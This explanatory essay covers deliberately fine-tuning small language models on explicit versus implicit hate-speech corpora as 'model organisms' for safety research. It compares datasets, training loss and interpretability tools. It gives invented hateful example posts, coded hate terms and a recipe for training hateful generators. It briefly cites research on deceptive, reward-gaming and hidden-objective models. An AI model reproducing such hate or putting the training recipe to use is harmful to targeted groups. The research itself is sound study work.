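# Explicit and implicit hate as fine-tuning data: how the corpus shapes a model organism

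## Model organisms, hate speech and fine-tuning

In AI safety research, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. To study hate speech this way, a researcher fine-tunes a small language model, which means continuing its training on a much narrower body of text, here a corpus of hateful posts or sentences. Some corpora are openly abusive, such as posts from the imageboard 4chan or toxic comments from the Jigsaw collection. Others, such as the machine-written statements in ToxiGen, are hostile mostly by implication.

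Here are two invented posts about the same unnamed group:

- "Another [SLUR] family on our street. Throw them out."
- "Such warm people. I just wouldn't leave one alone with the till."

A model fine-tuned on thousands of posts like the one with the slur might learn little beyond a few abusive words and when to produce them. Or it might learn to connect the group with threat and expulsion, with the slur as the usual way of expressing that connection. Posts like the one about the till contain no abusive word to copy, so a model trained on thousands of them would have to learn something else, maybe a link between the group and theft, or only the habit of following a compliment with a warning. Both models would write unpleasant things about the group, but they might differ internally, and a tool that works on one might not work on the other.

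### What makes a model organism useful

The term "model organism" comes from biology, where definitions still vary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). In his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic compares AI model organisms to mouse studies, in which researchers create an example of a disease in the lab and then try to understand it. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) wanted organisms mainly for deception and for gaming of the training signal, which are more elaborate failures than hate speech. But the two scientific uses they gave also apply to hate speech. An organism can help show what causes a failure, and researchers can use it to test techniques meant to catch or remove the failure, because they already know it is there.

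They also ranked organisms by realism. At the lowest level, a model shows the behaviour after explicit training or prompting. At higher levels, the behaviour appears in a set-up that favours it, then under normal training, and finally despite training designed to discourage it. A model fine-tuned on hate speech is at the lowest level. It gives almost no evidence about how likely an ordinary model is to write hate. This limitation matters less here because the question is what difference the kind of hateful text makes when someone trains on it. *On model organisms*, an essay on the history of the term, distinguishes studies of an intervention, like this one, from studies of production models or of models that happen to share some property.

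A useful model organism needs a known cause, a measurable behaviour, a comparison model and some resemblance to something that happens outside the laboratory.

Even when researchers choose the training data, they cannot easily tell which of its properties shaped the model, because a corpus has many properties at once. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to bring up submarines whenever the talk turned to military matters, once with examples drawn from existing datasets and once with synthetic ones. Both sets of models showed the quirk at matched rates, but it was generally harder to find with interpretability tools in the models trained on synthetic data. Authorship could also confound a comparison of hate organisms, since people wrote the 4chan posts and a machine wrote ToxiGen. A difference between organisms trained on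 the two might have nothing to do with explicitness.

For the behaviour, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give a simple measure. If $D$ is a set of prompts that ought to trigger the behaviour and $Y(x)$ is the set of outputs that count as showing it on prompt $x$, then the rate for a model $M$ is

$$r(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{M(x) \in Y(x)\}\big],$$

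that is, the share of prompts on which the behaviour appears. They compute the same rate on prompts without the trigger, to rule out a model that does the thing all the time. With hate speech the hard part is $Y(x)$. The usual instrument is a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how abusive a text is. One such classifier, Perspective API, gives each text a number between 0 and 1, and *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) uses it to choose among versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong trivia answers; the most toxic version averaged 0.24. For a model trained on polite stereotypes, though, a low score has two readings. The output may be harmless, or the classifier may have missed the hostility.

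The natural comparison is the starting model, before the hateful fine-tuning. Without it, researchers can't distinguish the effects of the hateful content from damage caused by the fine-tuning itself. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 small released organisms, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car, and found that chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the starting model's score and the naturalness of written reasoning to 46.7%. *Your model organisms might be fried* (2026), by Arcadia Alignment's model motivations team, describes organisms that recite their training data unprompted, with 15.2% of 18,584 completions mentioning fictional names from the fine-tuning documents. Some commenters on that post thought the evidence of damage was weak, and one argued that the damage matters for stress-testing auditors but not for much other work. In a comparison between two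 hate corpora, the damage probably matters most if one corpus causes more of it than the other.

Resemblance is the most disputed criterion. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 organisms. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had built several of these in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* to show emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data). An automated investigator given the changes in the models' activations on unrelated web text identified the broad topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33. An investigator that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace, so narrowly fine-tuned organisms may be unrealistically easy to interpret. Minder and colleagues recommend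 mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, which mostly removed the trace in their tests. Szablewski and colleagues dispute that this works reliably. In their eight comparisons with one tool, mixing made the trained quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and changed little in four.

How realistic a model organism needs to be depends on its purpose. The discussion of *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case organisms, which only have to be at least as hard a test as the real thing, from constructed ones, which have to behave like it. A hate organism built to find the limits of a filter is a worst-case organism, while one built to learn what hateful data does to a model needs to be realistic.

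### Explicit, implicit and coded hate

Explicit hate openly states hostility to a group, usually with slurs, insults or threats. Implicit hate conveys that hostility through stereotype, insinuation, irony or code, without openly abusive words. These definitions are close to those that *SMARTER* (2025) collects from existing datasets. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes Latent Hatred, a corpus that pairs every implicit post with a written "implied statement" of its meaning. For the post about the till, it would be something like "these people steal". A fair working test is that a post is implicit if its hostility shows only once somebody writes the implied statement down.

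Coded hate is implicit hate that relies on terms whose hostile meaning mainly insiders know. Researchers often use "coded" more loosely. *Cracking the Code* (2025) sorts implicit hate in Chinese and English into six encoding strategies (irony, metaphor, pun, argot, abbreviation and idiom). Only argot and abbreviation are clear cases of coded hate in the narrow sense. Outsiders can usually follow irony, but a harmless-looking abbreviation gives them no clue to its hostile meaning the first time they see it.

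Real posts do not divide cleanly into explicit and implicit hate. "[SLUR]s always have a cousin who can get it cheaper" contains both a slur and a stereotype. An annotator would probably label it explicit, but a model trained on it could learn the slur, the stereotype or both. "He called my brother a [SLUR] on the bus" contains the slur but no hate. Members of the group who have reclaimed the word may also use it among themselves without hate. Under one guideline quoted in *SMARTER*, context decides whether a text is hate speech, not the presence of certain words. The annotation rules of *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, also distinguish hate from mere vulgarity, so a tweet calling one named man an idiot does not count as hate.

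A post's label also depends on who annotates it and which definition they use. For *ToxVis*, Gunturi, Ding and Rho (2023) pooled several existing datasets, had three researchers check a sample by hand, and removed mislabelled posts as a result. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tests different definitions as prompts. Some of them count misinformation as a way to convey implicit hate, and one exempts attacks on a person's ideas or personality.

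The names for the two kinds of model have to be loose. An explicit-hate organism is a text generator fine-tuned on a corpus of mostly explicit hate, and an implicit-hate organism is one fine-tuned on a corpus of mostly implicit hate. The rest of the corpus could matter quite a lot, since a small share of slurs in otherwise polite text might be enough for the model to learn them.

### What fine-tuning does

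The procedure is the same for both kinds of text:

1. Software cuts each post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. At every position the model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to each token that could come next.
3. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes a penalty from it, the loss.
4. The program works out which small change to each adjustable weight would lower the loss, makes the changes, and goes on to the next batch of posts.

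For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

If the next token is the slur and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, the loss at that position is about 3.9. Once training has raised the probability to 0.3, the loss is about 1.2. The formula has no term for hate or for groups, and it gives a comma the same weight as a slur. The model learns things about the group only because they help it predict the next token.

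When the data are prompts and answers, Wang and colleagues compute the loss only on the answers. They also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and found that it preserved more of the starting model's abilities. A scraped forum post has no rejected counterpart, so using DPO for a hate organism requires writing or generating one.

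In full fine-tuning every weight can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction beside them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the model uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $d = k = 2048$ and $r = 16$, the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers against about 4.2 million in $W$, or 1.6%. This is cheap, and it gives the researcher a dial. Wang and colleagues multiplied $\alpha$ by a factor $q$ between 0 (the starting model) and 1 (the finished organism). In one organism with an age bias in its medical answers, the bias held steady down to $q = 0.8$ while other abilities recovered, and it fell below their threshold only at 0.6 and under.

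The starting model may be a base model, trained only to continue text, or an instruct model, further trained to answer as an assistant. A forum post is the kind of text a base model continues. An instruct model has usually been trained against abusive output, and that training may conflict more with slurs than with polite stereotypes, although this is a conjecture. In papers on model organisms, "base model" often means whatever model the fine-tuning started from. For example, the "base model" of Wang and colleagues' medical organisms is an instruct model.

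### Looking inside the model

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer while it processes text. Each layer produces a list of activations for each token, often a thousand or more, and this list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Comparing the activations for the same text before and after fine-tuning shows where the model has changed.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they encode a distinction, such as the one between hateful and harmless posts. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) use an even simpler method in *HatePrototypes*. They average the activations for each class and assign a new text to the class with the nearer average. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

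A direction is a vector in activation space that corresponds to a concept or behaviour. Subtracting the average activation for harmless posts from the average for hateful ones would give a candidate direction for hate. Wang and colleagues obtained a direction for honesty from honest and untruthful framings of the same statements.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to test what effect they have. Minder and colleagues used a similar method, replacing a fine-tuned model's activations along a single direction with those of the starting model. The fine-tuned model then got worse at predicting its fine-tuning text, so the direction had been contributing to its predictions.

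Steering means adding or removing a direction while the model generates text. When Minder and colleagues steered a model trained to favor cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response began with a "cozy cat coffee".

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that single features match things a person can name, such as a slur or a particular stereotype. Results vary. Szablewski and colleagues got little valid signal from SAEs on their own small models, though they cite an auditing game in which SAE features helped teams find a model's hidden objective.

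### The questions, and the missing experiment

Researchers can use these tools to ask what a hate organism represents, whether a set of words, a tone, a belief-like link between a group and a trait, or some mixture. They can also test what a toxicity classifier detects in the output, what a probe detects in the activations, and what changes after steering, filtering the next-token probabilities, or retraining. These tests could give different answers. A probe might easily find implicit hate in a model whose output no classifier flags, and a steering vector that removes slurs might leave the stereotypes unchanged.

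The direct way to compare explicit and implicit hate as fine-tuning data would be to train one copy of the same text generator on each, with the corpora matched for target groups, length, authorship and amount, and then give both copies the same tests. No published study appears to have done this. Any conclusion therefore has to rest on related evidence, and applying each piece of it to this comparison requires an inference.

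Descriptions of the corpora show only what a model could learn from them. The experiments closest in design to a comparison of the two organisms train a classifier on one corpus and test it on others. Proskurina and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the small language models BERT and OPT-125M on two implicit and two explicit benchmarks and tested each on the others. But their models learned to label hate, and a model can learn to tell two classes apart without learning to write either. Studies of model internals mostly look at models that weren't fine-tuned to be hateful. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an intervention trial, a replication that tries a toxicity-reducing method on implicit hate. Such trials usually vary the test text but not the training corpus. A method that handles slurs better than insinuation in such a trial might also work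 better on the explicit organism than on the implicit one, but nobody seems to have tested this.

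## What the explicit and implicit corpora contain

Researchers built most of these corpora to train or test classifiers, but a text generator fine-tuned on one learns from everything in it. Much of what a corpus contains depends on how the researchers collected posts. Searching Twitter for slurs returns tweets that contain them, while deleting every tweet with a slur leaves hate expressed in other words. Copying a whole forum brings in whatever its users talk about, and a lot of that isn't hate.

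### Corpora of open abuse

In *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) released 134.5 million posts made between June 2016 and November 2019 on /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan. GPT-4chan, a text generator that imitates the board, was trained on these posts. A thread on /pol/ opens with an image and a message, and other users reply, often citing an earlier post by its number. The 3.4 million threads average 39.6 posts each. Users are anonymous by default, and *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the board, describes its moderation as lax. About 27% of the posts came with an image, but the release includes only the images' metadata, so some of the text must refer to pictures that are missing from the data.

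The collection has no human labels. Papasavva and colleagues ran every post that had text through Perspective API, and 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 35% for insults and 33% for profanity. By this measure most posts on the board aren't toxic, though the classifier may well miss hostility that uses no rude words. They didn't count slurs directly, but in an automated topic analysis, racist slurs were among the most heavily weighted words for every year. One topic was about the 2016 US election, and others consisted of words like "people", "think" and "know".

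Jigsaw, a technology group at Google, has released two large sets of comments. The older set comes from a public competition, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. According to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, its comments were taken from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters could give a comment any of six labels, listed on Hugging Face as toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A related release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, has more than 100,000 comments, each labelled by several raters. The newer set, Civil Comments, is much larger. It has nearly two million online comments, 450,000 of which also have labels for the identities they refer to (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*). In both sets, the "obscene" label is the closest measure of profanity.

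The main label in both sets is toxicity. Borkan and colleagues define a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. The definition doesn't require a target group, so an invented comment like "Did you even read the article, you moron?" fits it. Hostility to a group has its own label, called identity hate in the older set and identity attack in Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, a copy of the newer one. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on "toxic Jigsaw comments" without selecting on that label will get a lot of quarrels between strangers, and calling the result an explicit-hate organism would be misleading.

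Two smaller corpora come from searches for particular words. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) started with Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hate speech. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had used a listed term, sampled about 25,000 of their tweets containing one, and had at least three crowd workers label each tweet. A majority agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets. The workers labeled only 5% of these, or about 1,240 tweets, as hate speech. They labeled another 76% as offensive but not hateful, a class that includes tweets in which people quote rap lyrics or use abusive words casually among themselves. Some tweets matched the list by accident, because it included words like "bird" and "charlie".

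The labels in this corpus also have problems. Some workers apparently reacted to a word without reading the tweet, and marked a complaint about a football team's racist name as hateful. Workers also tended to label racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. A researcher who keeps only the tweets labeled hateful will therefore lose some of the misogyny that the original search collected.

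*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) used a longer word list and searched Gab, a social network popular with the far right, as well as Twitter. The corpus has 20,148 posts with an average of 23 tokens. Three crowd workers labelled each post. The majority label was hateful for 5,935 posts, offensive for 5,480 and normal for 7,814, and all three workers disagreed on the other 919. The workers also highlighted the words that justified their label. The three most common content words in these highlights, two of them slurs, occur in 30% of the hateful posts, which suggests that the vocabulary is repetitive.

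In HateXplain, hate is also confounded with platform. About 88% of the hateful posts come from Gab, while 74% of the normal ones come from Twitter. A model fine-tuned on the hateful posts would learn Gab's writing style along with the hate, and any comparison with the normal posts would partly reflect differences between the two sites. The normal posts also aren't reliably harmless. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that a new classifier disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts, and that two reviewers judged 335 of those cases problematic, including "normal" posts with derogatory language about a group. The reviewers looked only at disagreements, so this isn't an error rate for the whole corpus, but it is a reason to check the normal class before using it as clean text.

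### Corpora of implicit hate

ToxiGen is the largest corpus on the implicit side and the only one here written by a machine. In *TOXIGEN*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements, half toxic and half benign, about 13 groups: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican, Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities. Each group has roughly 10,000 toxic and 10,000 benign statements. The statements average 90 characters, and 98.2% contain no word from a standard profanity list. For about 5% of the statements, the team used a toxicity classifier during generation to make the wording harder for classifiers to judge correctly. The team built the corpus to improve toxicity classifiers, and fine-tuning on it did improve them in its tests.

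Hartvigsen and colleagues checked 792 of the statements with human annotators, three for each statement. For 90.5% of these statements, a majority thought a person had written the text. Of the statements they found toxic, 94.6% also counted as hate speech, so at least the toxic ones seem to be a fair imitation of human hate.

A "toxic" label in ToxiGen means only that GPT-3 received a prompt meant to elicit toxic text. In a check of 8,960 statements, annotators agreed with this label for 58% of the statements generated by the ordinary method and 67% of those generated adversarially. In a smaller check, the figures were 68% and 40%, so it isn't clear which method gives noisier labels. Annotators agreed with at least 90% of the benign labels in both checks. Going by the larger check, roughly 40% of the training data for a model trained on the toxic half would be statements that readers don't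 clearly find toxic. These would dilute the hate, so a weak result from such a model might reflect the dilution more than the effect of implicit hate.

The Implicit Hate Corpus contains the human-written tweets from *Latent Hatred*, with written statements of what the tweets imply. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017 from the three most-followed Twitter accounts in each of eight ideological clusters of US hate groups. They kept tweets with words typical of each ideology, then removed those automatically classified as offensive and any others that contained a term from either of two lists of swear words and slurs. Three crowd workers labelled each of about 19,000 of the remaining tweets. By majority vote, 4,909 were labelled implicit hate, 933 explicit hate and 13,291 not hateful.

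ElSherief and colleagues found expletives in 3.2% of the hateful posts in their finished corpus. The low figure is unsurprising given the filtering, and it is weak evidence of how hate groups normally write. By the same count, expletives appear in 69.8% of the hateful tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues, who used search terms from a hate lexicon.

The third corpus is more mixed. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains 44,671 posts from Reddit (mostly from joke forums), existing Twitter datasets, and hate communities. Three annotators judged whether each post was offensive. If they thought it might be, and it referred to a group, they named the group and wrote out the stereotype. For example, a remark about not lowering standards to hire more women implies that women are less qualified. Annotators judged the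 post offensive in 44.8% of the annotations. The corpus is far from purely implicit, since ElSherief and colleagues found expletives in 28.5% of its hate class. They also found that 31% of the corpus's posts are questions that set up a mean joke. A text generator trained on it might learn the joke format more easily than anything about the groups.

These corpora overlap. The Social Bias Inference Corpus includes 3,008 of Davidson and colleagues' tweets and 4,016 posts from the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. ElSherief and colleagues later added posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and from Gab to their own corpus. ToxiGen also began with human-written sentences, and the toxic ones came from the same Stormfront and Reddit collections as posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. It is therefore risky to train on one corpus and treat another as an independent test without first checking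 for shared posts.

### Six kinds of implicit hate

ElSherief and colleagues also sorted the implicit tweets by function. Crowd workers agreed on the categories less than 30% of the time, so the team trained three research assistants, who reached moderate agreement and removed tweets they didn't consider hateful. That left 4,153 tweets. The team then added posts to the smaller categories.

| Category | What the posts do | First count | Final count |
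|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance | Present the majority as the real victim of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 |
| Incitement | Celebrate the in-group's power, or praise hate groups and their ideas | 1,176 | 1,269 |
| Inferiority | Imply that a group is lesser, or compare it to animals or disease | 241 | 863 |
| Irony | Attack a group through sarcasm, humour or satire | 134 | 797 |
| Stereotype | Tie a group to crime, terrorism or another bad trait, sometimes with false claims | 1,032 | 1,133 |
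| Threat | Call for the loss of a group's rights or safety, or intimidate it indirectly | 57 | 666 |
| Other | Fit none of the six | 58 | 80 |

A model would have to learn quite different things from each category. A stereotype links a group to a trait. Posts in the incitement category may name no target, since boasting about white brotherhood qualifies. In one irony example, the poster pretends to be horrified that Disney will have to hire Americans, and a reader has to know which hate group posted it to see that "Americans" means white Americans. One threat example is a plain demand to end all immigration by non-white people. It contains no abusive word, but readers don't need an implied statement to see the hostility, so it would probably count as explicit by the working test.

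Grievance, incitement and stereotype made up 88% of the tweets in the first count but 62% in the final version, because the team used a classifier to find more examples of the three rarest categories and took others from existing corpora. More than 90% of the posts in the threat category were added this way. That's sensible for training a classifier, which needs enough examples of each kind, but an implicit-hate organism is then trained on a mix of hostility that the original accounts didn't produce.

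Two model organisms trained on implicit hate could learn quite different things. One trained on grievance might complain about minorities' supposed privileges, while one trained on stereotypes might attribute crimes to them. This is a reason to record the mix of categories in the corpus as well as the label "implicit".

### Stereotypes and insider code

ToxiGen covers only part of this range. Hartvigsen and colleagues designed it to generate statements that name a minority group, and annotators found that these statements most often framed the group through a moral judgement. This design suits the study of stereotypes, but it leaves out much of what the Implicit Hate Corpus calls grievance and incitement, where the post may be about the majority group. It also tends to exclude coded hate, in which the writer often avoids naming the group.

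Coded language is part of normal conversation on /pol/. Papasavva and colleagues describe "goy", originally a Jewish term for non-Jews, as a word that users there mostly use in conspiracy theories about Jews. They also cite Tuters and Hagen's study of a million /pol/ posts that put triple parentheses around a word to mark its referent as Jewish. Neither the word nor the punctuation is abusive in itself. A reader can work out what they mean from how people use them across many threads, and a language model could in principle do the same. ToxiGen offers much less of that evidence because its statements are separate single sentences.

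Some coded language does get into ToxiGen, because GPT-3 was trained on plenty of forum text. In one statement, the speaker thanks "MGTOW", a misogynistic movement, for getting them through hard times. Annotators rated the statement non-toxic, probably because they didn't recognise the name. Validation by general crowd workers is therefore a poor way to find coded hate, since people who don't know a term will label it harmless.

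The Implicit Hate Corpus is a better choice than ToxiGen for training a model organism to use coded language. Members or followers of hate groups wrote its tweets, and some contain code. When ElSherief and colleagues read 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed, 15 contained hate symbols such as the abbreviation WPWW, for "white pride world wide". Because the sample included only tweets the classifier missed, it doesn't show how common code is in the whole corpus. Forum archives are the natural place to look for more coded text with its surrounding conversation, but they also contain explicit hate.

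### Explicit hate in implicit corpora, and the reverse

Crowd workers labeled 933 tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus as explicit hate, even though ElSherief and colleagues had already removed every tweet with a term from either list. The workers evidently saw open hostility in text without the usual vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues give an example from their own data, a tweet that calls everyone except Anglo-Saxon Protestants "foreign filth" with no right to be alive in the US. The tweet is openly hostile, but it contains no curse word and no slur for a particular group.

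This affects the published figures for how implicit a corpus is. Hartvigsen and colleagues list a "% implicit" for each of ten earlier datasets, such as 30.2% for Davidson and colleagues' tweets and 71.5% for the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Each figure is 100 minus ElSherief and colleagues' expletive share. A post therefore counts as implicit if it contains no word from the list, as the "foreign filth" tweet presumably would. ToxiGen's own 98.2% comes from the same kind of check and covers both benign and toxic statements. For toxic statements alone, the share ranges from 93.9% for those about Asian people to 99.8% for those about people with mental disabilities. This kind of check is a good measure of how often listed profanity appears in the data, but only a rough measure of how much of the hate is implicit.

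In a well-known sample of posts from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, ElSherief and colleagues found expletives in only 7.8% of the hateful posts, less than a third of the rate among hateful posts in a random sample from Gab. A researcher therefore can't infer from the source of a corpus that its hate is explicit, and should at least count the abusive words and read a sample of the posts.

A 4chan archive contains ordinary talk, slurs and coded language that insiders understand. A set of toxic Jigsaw comments contains many insults that don't target a group, and ToxiGen's toxic half includes many statements that annotators didn't rate as toxic. The labels "explicit" and "implicit" therefore describe individual posts better than they describe any of these collections.

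### Confounds in a comparison of 4chan and ToxiGen

/pol/ and ToxiGen differ in much more than explicitness. If one copy of a model were fine-tuned on /pol/ and another on ToxiGen, any of the other differences between the corpora could cause the two models to behave differently.

| Difference | /pol/ archive | ToxiGen | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Anonymous people | GPT-3 | An effect of machine-written text could pass for an effect of implicit hate |
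| Unit of text | Threads, on average 39.6 posts long | Single statements | One model learns to reply and argue, the other to make assertions |
| Length | No fixed length; 2.3% of posts have no text | About 90 characters on average | Longer outputs give a model more chances to write something hateful |
| Profanity | 33% of posts score above 0.5 for profanity on Perspective API | 1.8% of statements contain a listed word | Swearing at nobody in particular could pass for explicit hate |
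| Target groups | Whichever groups the users discuss, in uneven amounts | 13 minority groups in nearly equal amounts | A test about one group favours the model that saw more of it |
| Benign text | Unknown; 63% of posts score 0.5 or less for toxicity | Half by label, more by human rating | The models get different doses of hate |
| Label noise | No human labels, only classifier scores | 33% to 42% of "toxic" statements not rated toxic in the larger check | Selecting the "hateful" part means something different in each corpus |

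Profanity is hard to balance between the two corpora because slurs and insults are a large part of what makes hate explicit. A researcher can't remove them all and still have a typical explicit corpus, but could balance general swearing by choosing /pol/ posts that contain a slur and little other profanity.

Careful selection would also shrink several other differences. A researcher could take single /pol/ posts of about the same length as ToxiGen's statements, choose posts about the same groups, and have the same annotators label both sets. This would take a lot of labelling and remove the surrounding conversation, which contains most of the evidence about insider code.

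Authorship is harder to fix. Szablewski and colleagues found a trained quirk harder to detect in models fine-tuned on synthetic data, so if the ToxiGen model's hostility proved hard to find, GPT-3's authorship could explain it. A partial check is to train a model on the benign half of ToxiGen, which GPT-3 also wrote, about the same groups and at similar lengths. This would help separate the effect of the toxic statements from the effect of GPT-3's style, but it wouldn't provide an explicit counterpart to ToxiGen.

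To compare explicit and implicit hate, it seems better to take both from one source. The Gab Hate Corpus, which ElSherief and colleagues describe as the closest predecessor of their own corpus, labels both kinds in the same random sample of 27,665 Gab posts. The writers, format and annotation would therefore be much better matched than in a comparison of /pol/ with ToxiGen. However, only 9.1% of the posts are hateful, which leaves about 2,500 to divide between two models, and the explicit and implicit posts might still attack different groups.

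## What next-word training can learn from each kind of text

The fine-tuning loss is an average over the tokens of a text. To compare what each token contributes, it is easier to use the total,

$$L = -\sum_{t} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $x_t$. The less likely the model found a token, the more that token adds. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. Slurs are rare in most text, so a starting model will usually find them much less likely than the ordinary words around them.

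### A worked example

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an explicit sentence has eight tokens, one of them a slur. Before fine-tuning, the loss is 2.5 nats on each of the seven ordinary tokens and 8 nats on the slur, a probability of about 0.0003. Afterwards, the loss is 2.3 nats on each ordinary token and 3 nats on the slur, a probability of about 0.05. A sentence expressing a stereotype has twelve tokens and no slur, and the loss on each token falls from 2.5 to 2.2 nats.

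| | Explicit sentence | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 8 | 12 |
| Loss before fine-tuning | 25.5 | 30.0 |
| Loss after fine-tuning | 19.1 | 26.4 |
| Reduction | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Largest share from one token | 78% (the slur) | 8% |

The slur accounts for 5 of the 6.4 nats, so most of the improvement on the explicit sentence comes from making that one word more likely. The improvement on the stereotype comes equally from every word.

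The 3.6 nats do not necessarily all have to do with the group. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* gives this example of a ToxiGen statement: "The vast majority of [group] are poor because they don't value education." The stereotype depends mostly on three of the twelve words, "poor", "value" and "education". If each word were one token, those three would account for 0.9 of the 3.6 nats. The rest would come from words like "the" and "because", which a model can learn to predict without learning anything about the group.

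The size of the loss also isn't the size of the push that training gives. A model computes a score $z_k$ for every possible next token $k$ and then turns the scores into probabilities. As *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) sets out, if $y$ is the token that really came next, the gradient of its loss $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p(k) - \mathbf{1}\{k = y\}.$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is about −1.00 for the slur and about −0.92 for an ordinary token with a loss of 2.5 nats. One appearance therefore raises the slur's score only slightly more than it would raise an ordinary word's. The slur can gain more over a training run because it starts at a lower probability and because the same few slurs recur, as they do in HateXplain.

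Training doesn't always make a surprising word predictable. *Rho-1* (2024) tracked the loss on about 320,000 tokens during pretraining and found that 11% of them stayed hard to predict throughout, while the loss on another 12% rose. If a forum's users choose roughly at random among several insults, fine-tuning can teach a model to expect an insult but not to predict which one.

Two other papers differ on which tokens matter most in fine-tuning. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) argues that when data are scarce, the tokens a model is unsure about dominate the updates, because a token it already predicts confidently produces almost no gradient. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that common phrases and grammar are so numerous that they dominate training, leaving rare, informative words with little influence. Both could be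 right, since one hard token can have a large gradient while thousands of easier ones add up to more. Neither paper is about hate speech, but the second problem seems more worrying for implicit text, because the words that express a stereotype change from one statement to the next, whereas slurs in an explicit corpus are both surprising and frequent.

### How surprising the real corpora are

Researchers usually report surprise as perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. *Whispering Experts* (2024) gives perplexities for toxic Jigsaw comments under several models, including GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, also tested GPT2-XL, on 6,541 ToxiGen statements with human ratings. Here are both sets of results, each converted into the other's unit.

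| Text | Source | Perplexity | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, toxic | *Whispering Experts* | 195.6 | 5.28 |
| Jigsaw, identity hate | *Whispering Experts* | 158.5 | 5.07 |
| Wikipedia | *Whispering Experts* | 29.1 | 3.37 |
| ToxiGen, harmful | Hosseini and colleagues | 28.0 | 3.33 |
| ToxiGen, benign | Hosseini and colleagues | 22.5 | 3.11 |
| WikiText | Hosseini and colleagues | about 18 | 2.9 |

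Loss on Jigsaw's identity-hate comments is 1.7 nats per token higher than on Wikipedia text, while loss on harmful ToxiGen statements is only 0.4 higher than on WikiText, a benchmark built from Wikipedia articles. This fits the idea that explicit text gives fine-tuning more to learn. But the two teams used different procedures and different neutral text, and the Jigsaw comments are informal as well as abusive. Without a figure for harmless comments from the same talk pages, we can't tell how much of the higher loss comes from slurs and how much from typos and slang.

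The starting model matters too. Under Llama-v2 with 7 billion weights, identity-hate comments have a perplexity of only 42.5, and severely toxic comments are the least surprising of the six Jigsaw categories at 22.2. Under Falcon-7B, a model of similar size, identity-hate comments have a perplexity of 267.2. Choosing another starting model could therefore change the balance between slurs and other words. The choice may also affect later experiments, since a model with more toxic text in its pretraining data can have a cleaner internal direction for toxicity.

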